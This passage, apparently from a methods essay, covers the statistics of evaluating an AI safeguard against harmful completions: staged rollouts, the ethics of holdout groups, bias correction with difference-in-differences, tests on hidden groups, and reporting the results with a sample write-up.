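If that is unacceptable, the developer can make risky accounts more likely to go first. The comparison is still fair if the analyst compares flagged accounts only with other flagged accounts, or weights each account by the inverse of its probability. If each flagged account has a 90% chance of being in the first stage, the variance for that group is about 2.8 times as large as with an equal split. Protecting every flagged account at once would leave no comparison for the accounts where the safeguard may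 matter most.

A staged rollout measures only the early effect, because the comparison ends when everyone has the safeguard. It also doesn't prevent users from moving to unprotected accounts, so the developer should assign linked accounts together.

### Leaving a few accounts without the safeguard

To measure the lasting effect, the developer can withhold the safeguard from a small random group of users, called a *holdout*, after the rollout. This raises an ethical problem because the holdout provides information only by allowing harm that the safeguard would have prevented.

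The amount of harm is easy to estimate. Suppose the protected group is so large that nearly all the sampling error comes from the holdout. If the safeguard removes a fraction c of harm, and the developer wants the effect to be k times its standard error, then

extra harmful completions ≈ k²/c.

For chat, an effect of 18 with a standard error of 3 gives k = 6. With c = 0.5, the holdout would then allow about 70 extra harmful completions. If the result were barely significant (k = 2), the holdout would still allow about eight.

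The formula doesn't contain the rate of harm, so the number of extra harmful completions doesn't fall when harm is rarer. If one risky request in 100,000 led to a harmful completion without the safeguard, the holdout would need 1.6 million risky requests for a barely significant result, and about eight extra harmful completions would get through. Letting through eight more spam messages may be acceptable to learn whether a filter works, but letting through eight more useful answers about making a pathogen is not. The people at risk from those answers aren't the developer's users and haven't agreed to take part.

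For severe harms, the developer can generate the answer the model would have given without the safeguard, grade it, and never show it to the user. Like replaying recorded attacks, this doesn't capture how people would react. The developer can also randomise between two versions of the safeguard that it already considers safe enough to deploy. This estimates the difference between their effects, but not the total effect of either. For milder harms, a holdout is easier to defend if the developer sets a size limit and a stopping rule in advance, and excludes severe topics.

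### Testing the correction on hidden groups

A developer that can't randomise in the API can still test its correction on groups whose trial results it knows. It hides one group's results, estimates the correction from the rest of the trial, and predicts the safeguard's effect on the hidden group.

In chat, the bias for unflagged accounts was +2 and the DiD estimate for flagged accounts was −20, so the correction predicts −22 for flagged accounts. The trial estimate was −26. If the trial result for unflagged accounts is hidden instead, the correction predicts −14, but the trial estimate was −10. Both predictions are off by 4, but each error has a standard error of about 6, so this trial is too small to show whether the correction works.

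Hiding a random half of the trial is an easy test because the remaining half closely resembles it. A harder and more relevant test would hide a group that differs from the rest in the way the API differs from chat, such as all users of the mobile app or everyone who writes in a particular language. With trials in several products, the analyst could hide each product's results in turn and use the typical error as a guide to the error in the API. The analyst would still have to assume that the API is no more unusual than the products already tested.

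### What to report

The analyst should report the trial's result separately from anything that relies on the logs, and give the share of risky requests that the trial covered. The analyst should justify both ends of the range for b, and report sampling error separately from the range for bias, since more data reduces only the sampling error. Dimitriou and colleagues recommend showing the result for every value of the sensitivity parameter, along with any tipping point, so that readers who disagree with the analyst's range can use their own. The report should also list every hidden-group test, even those that failed.

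The analyst should choose the range before seeing the result. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, build a similar rule into DiD. The analyst sets a limit in advance on how far the groups may diverge before treatment. If they diverge by less, the analyst widens the interval to allow for a divergence of that size after treatment. If they diverge by more, the analyst reports no effect estimate. In a study of local government reform in Vietnam, this rule gave intervals for two outcomes and none for a third. The rule assumes that an acceptable divergence won't get worse after treatment, which may be false if a developer protects accounts after an unusually bad month.

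For the running example, a report might read as follows:

Chat accounts for 40% of risky requests. In a randomised trial there with paid testers, the safeguard prevented 18 harmful completions per 1,000 risky requests (95% interval 12 to 24). We have not randomised the safeguard in the API. If the bias in the estimate from the API logs is between −12 and +10 per 1,000, the safeguard prevents 10 to 23 harmful completions per 1,000 risky requests across all users, or 7 to 25 after allowing for sampling error. The low end assumes that, without the safeguard, three fifths of the earlier gap between protected and other API accounts would have closed, and the high end assumes that harm among protected accounts would have risen twice as much as among the others.

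The wider range includes the developer's threshold of 10, so the developer should randomise in the API before deciding if it would withdraw the safeguard below that threshold.
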